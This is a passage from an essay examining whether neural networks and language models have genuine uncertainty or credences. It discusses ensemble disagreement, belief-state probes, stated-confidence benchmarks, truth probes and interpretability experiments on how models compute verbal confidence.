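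*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that researchers have also used the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many things. For example, the average entropy is at best an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and it can be very inaccurate when there is little data.

Other problems come from the formula itself. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of the two quantities. Suppose ten networks choose between bear and zebra, and their average probability for "bear" is 0.99. The total uncertainty is 0.081 bits. The networks disagree as much as possible if nine of them output 1 and the tenth outputs 0.9, but their average entropy is then still 0.047 bits. The formula must therefore attribute more than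 half of the uncertainty to the data, whatever its real cause. In experiments with image classifiers, Christensen and colleagues found that disagreement made up only about 20% of the total uncertainty in the largest networks. This alone does not show that those networks had little left to learn.

It is also unclear which ensembles should count as the most uncertain. If half the networks in a large ensemble output 1 and half output 0, the disagreement is 1 bit. If their outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the disagreement is only about 0.28 bits. Critics think the even spread represents complete ignorance and should get the highest value. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this among several reasonable requirements that the measure violates. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) responds that the amount of model uncertainty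 depends on how one chooses to score predictions, and questions whether the even spread should always get the highest value.

### Whose uncertainty is the disagreement?

When one network outputs 0.99 for a picture and another outputs 0.01 for the same picture, neither is close to undecided. Similarly, if one doctor is nearly sure that a patient has flu and another is nearly sure that the patient doesn't, a hospital that consults both has a reason to be unsure, even though neither doctor is unsure. If an engineer deleted one of the networks, the other would respond to every picture exactly as before, but there would be no disagreement left to measure.

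A natural reply is that the disagreement does reveal something about each network, since it shows that the network's training data would have allowed a different answer. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the standard measure treats a network's weights as random. This makes sense for an ideal learner, who would be uncertain because they spread credence over many possible settings of the weights. But a network in use has one setting and normally keeps no record of the alternatives. The word "model" obscures this difference because, as *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, observes, it can refer either to the trained network or to the whole class of functions from which training selected it.

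Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble isn't always good evidence about the training data either. Young proves that under one idealised form of training, the disagreement shrinks to zero while real model uncertainty remains. Under another, it depends on how widely the engineers varied the starting weights. Where disagreement is reliable, it shows that the data don't settle a question, which is evidential uncertainty, but not that any of the networks is unsure.

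The ensemble as a whole is a better candidate. A program that ran ten networks and referred the question to a person for help whenever the networks disagreed might well be uncertain, for the same reasons as the hospital.

Disagreement can also arise inside a single network. In a method called Monte Carlo dropout, engineers run one network many times on the same picture, switching off a random selection of its units each time. The spread of answers reflects a disposition of that network, though one that appears only when someone interferes with it. Christensen and colleagues also report Andreas Kirsch's proposal that a large network may work like an ensemble, averaging many smaller predictions internally. This could help explain why large networks disagree so little with each other. If later layers responded to conflict among those internal predictions, the case that the network itself is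 uncertain would be much stronger.

### Uncertainty in the weights

Rosa uses "model uncertainty" to mean a gap in one network's knowledge, without comparing that network to others. The gap lies in the weights, and Rosa claims that a network with such a gap is always uncertain itself. Data uncertainty, by contrast, can exist without any subjective uncertainty.

Rosa's example of data uncertainty is a network that learns to sort product reviews into sincere and sarcastic ones. The people who labelled the training data all agreed that "This product sucks" is sincere, but they disagreed about reviews with phrases such as "Thanks a lot", where the words alone don't show what the writer meant. The trained network might still classify a review that says "Thanks a lot" as sincere without being uncertain about it. A network trained with log loss could instead learn to output 0.5 for these reviews.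 Data uncertainty can therefore lead to subjective uncertainty, but it doesn't have to.

To illustrate model uncertainty, Rosa describes a network that sorts animals into mammals and non-mammals but has not had enough training. It classifies some bears as mammals but not others. If it classified even one bear as a non-mammal, Rosa would say that its weights encode the false claim that not all bears are mammals, so the network would be wrong rather than uncertain. But if it leaves all the remaining bears undecided, it is uncertain whether all bears are mammals. This uncertainty consists in how the network would respond to one bear after another, and no formula or output vector expresses it. Rosa regards it as an attitude to a question rather than to a proposition.

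A network can be uncertain in this way only if it has an output that means "neither". If it has a single output unit whose value is always 1 for "mammal" or 0 for "non-mammal", it has to classify every animal as one or the other. An engineer could add a third value, such as 0.5, or use two output units, with ⟨1, 1⟩ for "mammal", ⟨1, 0⟩ for "non-mammal", and ⟨0, 1⟩ and ⟨0, 0⟩ for neither. But labeling ⟨0, 0⟩ "undecided" doesn't guarantee that it means this, because it would mean a third kind of animal if the rest of the system treated it as one.

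Rosa's claim that model uncertainty is always subjective is true mainly because of how Rosa defines the term. Suppose a network can only answer yes or no to whether an animal is a mammal, and it has never seen a polar bear. It confidently classifies the first one as a non-mammal, while other networks trained on the same data classify it as a mammal. Most engineers would call this a clear case of model uncertainty. Rosa would say that the network has no uncertainty, only a false opinion. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they describe different things. Rosa suggests that machine-learning researchers mean by "epistemic" uncertainty roughly what Rosa means by "subjective" uncertainty. This seems wrong for any researcher who measures epistemic uncertainty by how much an ensemble of networks disagrees, because that disagreement is not a measure of doubt in Rosa's sense.

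The network's uncertainty may also not be about bears in general. Perhaps it is undecided about some bears because their photographs have snowy backgrounds, and nothing in the network groups bears together as a kind. Rosa avoids this difficulty by supposing that the input layer already registers that a bear is present, but the input to a real image classifier is only a list of pixel values. It would be easier to show that such a network is undecided about particular pictures than that it is uncertain about the general claim.

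### Untrained networks and unrelated questions

Rosa adds a condition to avoid calling the mammal network uncertain about where you are. A network is uncertain whether p if its weights encode neither p nor its negation and it is "designed to have a stance" on whether p.

A network with random weights challenges this condition. Before training, an image classifier knows nothing about the pictures it will sort, though engineers designed it to have a stance on them. Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, found that untrained networks often give high probabilities and favour some classes over others. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, proved that a network's structure can even lead it to assign every input to the same class before training. It is more plausible that such a network has no opinion at all than that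 it firmly believes every picture shows, for example, a frog, as we would have to say if we went by its outputs. No evidence about the pictures helped produce its answers.

Cheon and Paik reduced the problem by first training their networks on random noise with random labels. The labels were unrelated to the inputs, so the networks could do no better than give each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1. After the networks were then trained on real photographs, the networks' confidence matched their accuracy much more closely than it did in networks without the noise training.

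After the noise training but before it has learned from any photographs, one of these networks outputs about 0.1 for each class, whatever picture it receives. It favours no answer, and its engineers designed it to have a stance, so it appears to meet Rosa's condition. But it would respond to a clear photograph of a frog much as it responds to noise, so it seems ignorant about the pictures rather than uncertain about them.

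A defender of Rosa could say that someone who had never seen any of these animals would also spread their credence evenly over all ten names. But that person would start learning once shown labelled examples, whereas the network would learn from them only if a learning algorithm were still adjusting its weights. The network and the algorithm together are therefore better candidates for being uncertain than the network alone with its weights frozen.

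So a network can be designed to have a stance on a question and still be merely ignorant of the answer. The condition is also hard to apply to a general-purpose system such as a language model, which nobody designed to have a stance on any particular patient's diagnosis. But if being designed to answer all kinds of questions is enough, the model was designed to have a stance on almost everything, including where you are.

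Rosa's explanation of the condition suggests a better one. Rosa writes that a network can be uncertain about where you are only if its inputs can carry relevant information. That isn't quite sufficient. A photograph of a monkey in a palm tree carries some information about where the photographer was, but the animal classifier does nothing with it. We could require that the network have a state that concerns the question and that relevant information would change. The classifier has no state that concerns your location, and the frozen network has none that a picture could change. This condition separates ignorance from uncertainty without referring to what the engineers intended.

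### Probabilities over hidden states

A network computes its output vector last, so it never uses that vector. Any probabilities in its earlier layers would be better candidates for credences, because later layers could use them. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such probabilities in small versions of the transformer, the type of network most language models are based on.

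They trained the transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between states that an observer cannot see and emit a symbol with each move. One example in their paper repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins in the middle has to work out from the symbols which of the three steps comes next.

Suppose the observer sees 0 and then 1. These must be the fixed pair, so the next symbol is the random bit, which is 1 with probability 0.5. Now suppose the observer sees 1 and then 0. Either the 1 was fixed and the 0 was random, in which case a fixed 0 comes next, or the 1 was random and the 0 was fixed, in which case a fixed 1 comes next. These are equally likely, so the probability of a 1 is again 0.5. The next-symbol probability alone therefore doesn't show whether the observer knows the hidden state and is waiting for a random bit, as after 01, or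 doesn't know the hidden state and could predict the next symbol if they did, as after 10.

The best possible predictor keeps a belief state, as the tiger agent does, and updates it after every symbol. Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief state for each sequence and tested whether a linear formula could recover it from the transformer's activations. For a process with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal, and the same fractal emerged gradually in the network's activations during training. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled the belief states among the sequences, so the method does not find it in just any set of activations.

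In another process, the first two bits are random, and the third is 1 only when they differ. Many of the process's 36 belief states lead to the same prediction for the next symbol, so a transformer that represented only that prediction should not distinguish between those states. But the distances between the transformer's representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and matched the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained this structure, so the researchers had to combine the activations of all the layers to find it.

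These were tiny systems, with three to five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks calculate by Bayesian updating. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the work to six openly available language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They prompted the models with long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden processes. They had designed 30 of the processes for the study, so the models had probably never encountered those 30. With enough letters in the prompt, linear formulas could recover the belief states from the activations, with a best fit between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process.

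Balcells and colleagues also replaced the part of the activations that encoded the current belief state with one that matched a different sequence. The model's predictions moved towards those that suited the inserted belief state, whereas inserting an unrelated belief state did not have this effect. This is stronger evidence than the linear formulas alone, because a network can contain information that does not affect its behaviour. The evidence is still incomplete, because a belief state includes the information needed to predict the next letter, and that information alone may have caused the changes. Balcells and colleagues could not establish whether the rest of the belief state influences later predictions.

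Calling these activations a "belief state" does not make them beliefs, as McDermott would have pointed out. But they change with the evidence, and at least some of what they encode affects what the model predicts. Unlike a single output probability, they can also distinguish doubt about the hidden state from the unpredictability of a coin flip. That makes a good case for attributing to the networks something like credences, at least in Chalmers's generalized sense, about which step a letter-generating process has reached. It is harder to test whether a language model has anything similar for a claim such as "this patient has flu", because nobody can calculate the correct belief state for ordinary text and compare it with the activations.

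## From a language model's outputs to its confidence in a claim

Researchers often report, for example, that a language model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Keeling and Street conclude that researchers generally mean such statements literally. They also ask whether models have these credences, or degrees of confidence, and conclude that even if they do, current methods may be giving the wrong numbers.

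### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

A researcher who calls a model 75% confident might mean only that it gives a certain token a probability of 0.75. Keeling and Street reject this reading because researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world, not just in claims about which token comes next. Or the researcher might mean only that some procedure extracts a useful number from the model. A hospital could use that number if three in four answers marked "75%" were right, even if the number reflected no state of the model. But the researchers who developed such procedures often say they want models to be honest about what they know. They also warn that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person, which wouldn't be a concern if they wanted only calibration.

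The argument is convincing as applied to the researchers whom Keeling and Street quote, but an engineer who only needs to know which answers to double-check may mean something weaker. Even if people sincerely attribute a state to something, it may lack that state.

On Keeling and Street's mentalist view, a model's credences, or degrees of confidence, would have to be the same kind of state as a person's, but in a computer instead of a brain. The most promising argument that models have credences is that this would explain what they can do. For example, a model that receives only text can find its way around a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has credences about where things are. Keeling and Street reply that the model may only have learned statistical patterns in language.

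These explanations may be compatible. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of symbols. These transformers also learned only statistical patterns, and in doing so developed activations that tracked the probabilities of hidden states.

Keeling and Street find some further evidence inside language models, whose activations contain information about whether a sentence is true. But a model's desires could carry the same information as beliefs would, if the claims it wanted to be true mostly were true. Also, a state that marks sentences as true or false need not come in degrees, whereas a credence does.

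### Asking for a number

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model, for example, "How confident are you that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" If the model answers "75%", the researcher records a credence of 0.75. Keeling and Street object that software usually draws the model's tokens at random, so the recorded number is only one of several that the model could have produced.

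A noisy report can still be evidence, so randomness alone isn't a serious problem. A researcher can ask many times and look at the typical answer, or have the software always pick the most probable token. A bigger problem is that the number the model reports depends on how the researcher asks. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks use a single wording, as if a different one would give the same result.

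In tests, recent models differed widely in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76% of the questions correctly, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.069. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 55% correctly and had a gap of 0.344. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of at least 90% for almost all of its answers. In one condition, it gave 123 such answers with an average stated confidence of 98.5%, and 83% of them were correct.

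*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) gave models the harder task of naming a text's author. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% but was right 5% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol's average stated confidence, 14%, was much closer to its accuracy of 11%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tended to understate their confidence. They named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80% or more in only 0.3% and 0.4% of their answers, respectively.

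But good calibration is weak evidence of a credence. A model that always stated 90% would be perfectly calibrated on any set of questions where it got 90% right, even if the number had nothing to do with the individual questions. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found something close to this when Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, had to choose the right name for the food in a photograph. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. This looked reasonable for clear photographs, where it was right 99% of the time. For very dark ones, its accuracy fell to 22%, but its average stated confidence was still 0.87.

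Ferdous measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. With badly blurred photographs, the model's stated confidence scored 0.57, while the average probability of the tokens in its answer scored 0.96. These figures rest on only about seven wrong answers, and in the darkest photographs, where there were many more errors, the token probabilities scored 0.62. Still, the results suggest that a model's stated confidence can miss information available in its token probabilities.

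### Sampling many answers

A researcher can ask a model 100 times who directed *Fight Club* and count the answers, instead of asking how confident it is. If the model answers "David Fincher" 95 times, the researcher infers a credence of about 0.95 that Fincher directed it. If it answers "David Fincher" 40 times, "Sofia Coppola" 35 times and "Quentin Tarantino" 25 times, the inferred credence in Fincher is about 0.4.

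The counts depend on settings that the user chooses, such as the temperature T, by which the software divides the model's scores. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" a probability of 0.3 when T = 1. With T = 0.5, the probability of "Yes" becomes

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84,

and with T = 2 it falls to about 0.60. If the model has a credence, it presumably lies in the weights, which are the same in all three cases.

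The sampling method can also affect how certain a model seems. In top-p sampling, the software draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold p. If "Yes" has a probability above 0.5 and the threshold is 0.5, that set contains only "Yes", so the model answers "Yes" every time and seems certain.

Keeling and Street think researchers can avoid both distortions by setting the temperature to 1, the value that developers typically use in training, and drawing from all the tokens. But Keeling and Street still see no positive reason to expect the frequencies to match the model's credences. The frequencies of people's answers generally don't match theirs. Someone who is 70% confident that Fincher directed the film will probably say "Fincher" every time they have to give a name, not seven times in ten. Answers can also vary when there is no doubt. A model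 that has to name a planet might say "Mars" half the time and "Jupiter" the other half, while being sure that both are planets.

For one-word answers, sampling at a temperature of 1 is just a slow way to estimate the token probabilities. Sampling is more useful for longer answers, which can express the same claim in many ways. In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed grouping the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. This measure, semantic entropy, uses the same formula as the entropy of a classifier's prediction, but with a probability for each meaning instead of each label.

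Suppose ten answers consist of four that read "David Fincher", three that read "Fincher", two that read "It was David Fincher" and one that reads "Quentin Tarantino". If we treat these as four different answers, the entropy is about 1.85 bits, which suggests considerable uncertainty. But the first three wordings mean the same thing, so there are really nine answers for Fincher and one for Tarantino. The semantic entropy is

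−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* cites evidence that semantic entropy is better than raw token probabilities at detecting when a model is making things up. Semantic entropy removes variation that comes only from wording, but not the effects of temperature. It also can't detect an error that the model makes every time, since ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero.

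### From token probabilities to a credence

Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities can read them directly and don't need to sample. They then need a rule that connects the probability of a token to a credence in a claim, which Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. Suppose a researcher asks a model, "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", and it gives these probabilities for the next token:

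| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.55 |
| yes | 0.10 |
| No | 0.20 |
| probably | 0.12 |
| all others | 0.03 |

The simple bridge principle equates the model's credence with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.55. But lowercase "yes" is a different token with the same meaning, so there is no reason to exclude its probability.

The additive principle therefore adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean yes:

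0.55 + 0.10 = 0.65.

If we treat "No" the same way, the model's credence that Fincher did not direct the film is 0.20. The two credences add up to 0.85 rather than 1 because some of the probability goes to other tokens, including irrelevant ones such as "triangle".

The normalised principle ignores everything except the tokens for yes and no:

0.65 / (0.65 + 0.20) ≈ 0.76.

This is reasonable for "triangle" but not for "probably", which is a good answer to the question. The mistake is small here, but suppose another model gives "probably" a probability of 0.90 and "Yes" and "No" 0.05 each. The normalised principle assigns that model a credence of 0.5, although it will almost always answer that Fincher probably directed the film.

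How likely a model is to produce a word and how much confidence the word expresses are measured on different scales. Treating "probably" as, for example, 70% of a yes would combine the two. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to turn a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into a single degree of confidence. Telling the model to answer only "Yes" or "No" would avoid the problem in practice, but only by preventing it from giving the answer that may best describe its state.

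Even a rule that handled every token could give different credences for different wordings of the same question. "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" means the same as the original question, but the model may give different probabilities when asked it. The credence is supposed to be in the claim, so it shouldn't depend on which wording the researcher chose.

How serious this is depends on the size of the difference. If one question gave 0.76 and the other 0.71, an interpretivist could say that the model's credence is inexact, as we might say of Nora's confidence that it will rain. If they gave 0.9 and 0.2, it would be hard to say that the model had any stable degree of confidence in the claim.

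The methods can also give different results about what changes a model's confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) compared the confidence models stated in conversation with P(True), the probability a model gives the token "True" when shown its own answer and asked whether it is true. Stated confidence changed mostly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and it depended on the length of the conversation, not on evidence. P(True) hardly changed when the user repeated the question or agreed with the answer, but it did change when someone contradicted the answer. At most one of these measures can accurately track the model's credence.

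### Conditions for a belief inside the model

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes looking for beliefs in a model's activations. Economists can offer people bets or pay them for accurate forecasts to measure their confidence, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal their beliefs. This reason is weaker now that models carry out long tasks as agents, but researchers can still examine and alter a model's activations in ways that are impossible with a human brain.

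The usual tool is a probe, a small program that takes some of a model's activations as input and predicts something from them, such as whether the sentence that the model has just processed is true. The linear formulas that recovered belief states from transformers were probes of this kind. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for treating what a probe finds as a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

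- Accuracy: the representation should mostly be right about claims that the model has had the chance to learn, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well.
- Coherence: it should treat "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than seven" alike, and give opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation. Degrees of belief should roughly obey the probability axioms.
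- Uniformity: it should work in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on it, as a thinker relies on a belief, in producing its output.

Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false and it then recommends a newspaper, this is evidence that the model uses that representation to choose its recommendation.

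Uniformity is the most debatable of these conditions. A model could track the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another, and it would still have beliefs, though they would be harder to find. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this and describe uniformity as a practical requirement. They want a probe they can trust on questions whose answers nobody knows, and a probe that works only on the subjects used to build it would not help.

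Earlier probes did badly on some of these conditions. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences that researchers had labelled true or false, and the probes were usually right about new subjects. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with the model LLaMA 30b and added negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Of the six probes they tested on two sets of negated sentences, five did worse than chance. The probes may have been detecting something that usually goes with truth, such as a familiar association between "earth", "orbit" and "sun", which is just as strong in the negated sentence.

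Collin Burns and colleagues had developed a method that needs no labels. It looks for a probe that gives a sentence and its negation probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that add up to 1. A probe that always returned 0.5 would satisfy this without detecting anything, so the method also penalises indecision. The total penalty for each pair is

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests on LLaMA 30b, these probes achieved low penalties but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, where 50% is the minimum possible. A probe's output also may not be the model's credence. Under the formula, the penalty is 0.16 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 but 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01, so training pushes the probe towards 0.99 even if the model is close to undecided. Probes trained on labelled sentences have a related problem, because training adjusts their probabilities to fit the labels rather than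 any confidence the model has.

Later results are more favourable but still mixed. In the discussion of *How well do truth probes generalise*, a researcher describes a comparison of LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, in which probes carried over to new kinds of sentence better in the larger models. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether probes respond to evidence. The researchers gave Llama 2 and OLMo models a description of a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by the claim "The children are wet". The description generally affected the probe's output for the claim. When the researchers shifted the model's representation of a description towards true or false, the output for the claim tended to change too. Responding to evidence in this way is part of the functional role of belief, but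 unrelated descriptions and strings of random characters often changed the output as well.

A probe can also disagree with the model's own answer. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In one example, a model asked "Is Sting a police officer?" gives "yes" a probability of 70%, while a probe gives a 90% probability that "yes" is wrong. Some researchers had described such cases as lying. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model's answer was uncertain, and confident contradictions were rare except in one of three sets of questions. Combining the probe with the answers was more accurate than using either alone in four of six tests. The answers therefore contained information that the probes missed, so the probes had not simply uncovered what the models "really" believed.

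In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Large models did well on accuracy, but coherence was only moderate. Shifting their activations along a direction identified by a probe reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence that they meet the use condition. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires.

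The evidence that models use these representations matters most, because it addresses the suspicion that probes only detect something correlated with truth that the model ignores. Some doubt remains, since the representation a model uses might be of what most people think. Moderate coherence is no reason to deny that models have beliefs, since people aren't fully coherent either. But these results support belief more than credence, because a model with no degrees of confidence could still have a direction that separates true sentences from false ones.

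### How a model produces a stated confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for degrees of confidence by tracing where a model's stated confidence comes from. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model with 62 layers. They showed the model a trivia question and its earlier answer, then asked it to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

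They compared two hypotheses. The model might work out its confidence only when asked, by going back to the question and answer. Or it might automatically assess the answer right after processing it, store the result and retrieve it when asked. This can be tested because a transformer's activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations at the line break after the answer can't reflect a later request. If those activations already contain a confidence rating that affects what the model states, the model must have formed the rating before the request.

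In the first experiment, the researchers calculated the difference in activations between answers with high and low ratings, then added or subtracted it. Doing this at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. It also worked at the colon just before the rating, where the effect was largest in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token right after the line break.

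Next, they replaced the model's input for the answer with an average over other answers. The model could no longer assess the answer, and its confidence fell to the lowest rating. Restoring the original activations in one layer at the line break recovered about a quarter of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none.

The researchers tested whether the activations at the line break carried information about confidence or only about the answer itself by transplanting them from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence answer made the model less confident in an answer it had rated highly, although the question and answer stayed the same. Activations from another high-confidence answer had much less effect. The transplanted activations therefore carried at least some information about confidence.

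Finally, the researchers blocked some tokens from receiving information from others. With a short prompt, blocking the final colon from receiving information from the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did, while blocking it from receiving information from the line break changed about 21%. With the longer prompt, blocking information from the line break made no difference, probably because the information could also reach the colon through the instructions. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that Gemma forms its confidence just after the answer and retrieves it later, though Kumaran and colleagues think other mechanisms may contribute.

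They also asked whether the stored state was just a record of how probable the answer's tokens had been. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Altering activations just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token, did not change the stated confidence. A system that assesses its answer separately could notice a mistake after making it, which would be impossible if its confidence were simply the strength of its original choice.

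The extra information in Gemma's stated confidence didn't make it better at picking out wrong answers. On the measure Ferdous used, stated confidence scored 0.71, slightly worse than the 0.75 for average token probability. Some of the extra 38% may reflect influences on confidence that are unrelated to whether the answer is right.

Similar experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results. Magistral Small 24B writes out its reasoning before it answers. Transplanting activations at the line break also changed its rating, but erasing them did not, apparently because the reasoning contained other copies of the information. All three are fairly small models with public weights, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

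### Are stated confidences only imitation?

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) states the worry about self-reports, which is that a language model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. For a similar reason, Keeling and Street do not count models' reports as evidence that models have credences. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* likewise suggests that a model asked what it believes probably just produces a reasonable reply without consulting its own state.

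In the experiments on Gemma, the model's confidence rating depends on a state that the model formed before anyone asked for the rating. When researchers alter this state, the rating changes, even though the question, the answer and the request stay the same. This is strong evidence against the idea that a model makes up a suitable number on request. Keeling and Street wanted a mechanism that connects a model's credences to its reports, and the route from the answer through the line break to the rating is a good candidate.

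But the stored state could come from imitation. People usually sound sure about capital cities and less sure about the dates of medieval battles. A model might have learned from their writing to estimate how confident a person would be in an answer, and might do so automatically after every answer. Kumaran and colleagues show when the state forms and what it affects, but their findings don't rule this out.

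A better test would use questions on which models and people differ in reliability, such as the authorship task. Few people could name the author of an anonymous text, so human writing offers little guidance on how confident to be. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 still made very few confident mistakes, and they were generally right more often than their stated confidence implied. This is hard to explain if they were only copying how people talk about such guesses. Their developers may have trained them to state accurate numbers, but the numbers would then depend on the models' own successes and failures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fits the imitation hypothesis much better, since its confidence averaged 43% and its accuracy was 5%.

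A model's report of its confidence can also distort a real internal state. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that probes could recover well-calibrated confidence from the activations of a model that predicts events, although the model's stated probabilities were overconfident. According to *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026), training on human feedback makes such overconfidence worse because it rewards answers that sound confident. A model could therefore have a reasonable degree of confidence but have learned to overstate it. However, as with other probes, the good calibration may come from the probe's own training.

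*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that, in the models and task it studied, probes could detect that a calculation was using corrupted input, but the models' stated confidence did not reflect this. Stated confidence worked like a yes-or-no check on whether the final answer looked plausible, rather than a graded assessment of the steps that led to it. This is consistent with the results for Gemma, since a model could also check an answer's plausibility just after producing it and store the result. Such a check would still assess the answer, but more crudely than a percentage suggests.

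There is good evidence that Gemma has a state that assesses an answer and helps determine the confidence the model reports. To count as a credence on Keeling and Street's mentalist account, that state would also have to help explain what the model does when nobody asks how confident it is, such as whether it answers a question or declines to.

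## Does the state do the work of uncertainty?

A model could say it is 60% confident in a diagnosis and then recommend a risky treatment exactly as it would if it were certain. A doctor might still find the number useful, but it would be hard to call it the model's own doubt. Rosa holds that a state counts as uncertainty only if it plays a particular causal role. This view applies the philosopher Jerry Fodor's principle that beliefs, intentions and other attitudes each have their own causal powers.

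### The expected effects

Suppose the diagnostic program has a credence of 0.7 that a patient has flu. If the program is uncertain, we would expect the 0.7 to affect what it does in several ways:

- Hedging: it prints "probably flu" instead of "flu".
- Withholding an answer: it gives no diagnosis to a user who has asked for one only if it is nearly certain.
- Seeking information: it orders a laboratory test, if the test is cheap enough and the result could change the treatment.
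- Responding to stakes: it recommends rest and fluids, but not a drug with dangerous side effects.
- Revising on evidence: a positive test raises the 0.7 and a negative test lowers it.
- Passing doubt on: if a drug helps 80% of flu patients and nobody else, the program's confidence that the drug will help this patient is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, not 0.8.

Rosa mentions hedged assertions and hesitation over decisions that depend on the answer. The tiger agent sought information, revised on evidence and responded to stakes.

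As with the tiger agent, one missing effect is weak evidence that uncertainty is absent. An unsure doctor may speak without hedging to calm a frightened patient. One effect is also weak evidence that uncertainty is present, because the effects have to vary with the state. A program that prints "probably" before every diagnosis hedges regardless of the patient.

### An output that nothing uses

Rosa applies this requirement to the animal classifier's output probabilities, which the network never uses. If no other program reads them either, they have no effects, so they aren't uncertainty, however well calibrated they are.

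During training, a learning algorithm does read these outputs to adjust the weights. Rosa replies that the algorithm does this with every output, whether or not it looks like doubt.

The arithmetic of training supports Rosa. For a single output p with a logistic function and log loss, the algorithm's correction to the score is proportional to y − p, where y is 1 if the picture shows a bear and 0 if it doesn't. For a picture of a bear, an undecided output of 0.5 leads to a correction of 0.5, a confident and correct output of 0.99 leads to one of 0.01, and a confident but wrong output of 0.01 leads to one of 0.99. The algorithm therefore responds to error, and makes its largest corrections when the output is confident and wrong. It can do this only because someone has supplied the right answer. It would be different if the algorithm sent a person exactly the pictures with outputs near 0.5 to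 label, because the output would then cause the system to seek information it lacked.

Rosa thinks that uncertainty in the weights passes the test more easily. The network that leaves some bears undecided is uncertain whether all bears are mammals, and Rosa says that this general uncertainty causes it to be uncertain about particular bears. But if the general uncertainty is just how the network would respond to each bear, it doesn't cause those responses, any more than a glass breaks because it is breakable. The weights cause them, whether or not we call the network's state uncertainty. Also, the supposed uncertainty about a particular bear is an output such as ⟨0, 0⟩, which by Rosa's own argument is not uncertainty until something uses it.

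In a chatbot, software uses the token probabilities to choose the next token. That isn't enough for the probabilities to play the role of doubt, since the die-rolling program also turned probabilities into varied printouts. We need to know whether a model's confidence in an answer affects what it does with the answer.

### Declining to answer

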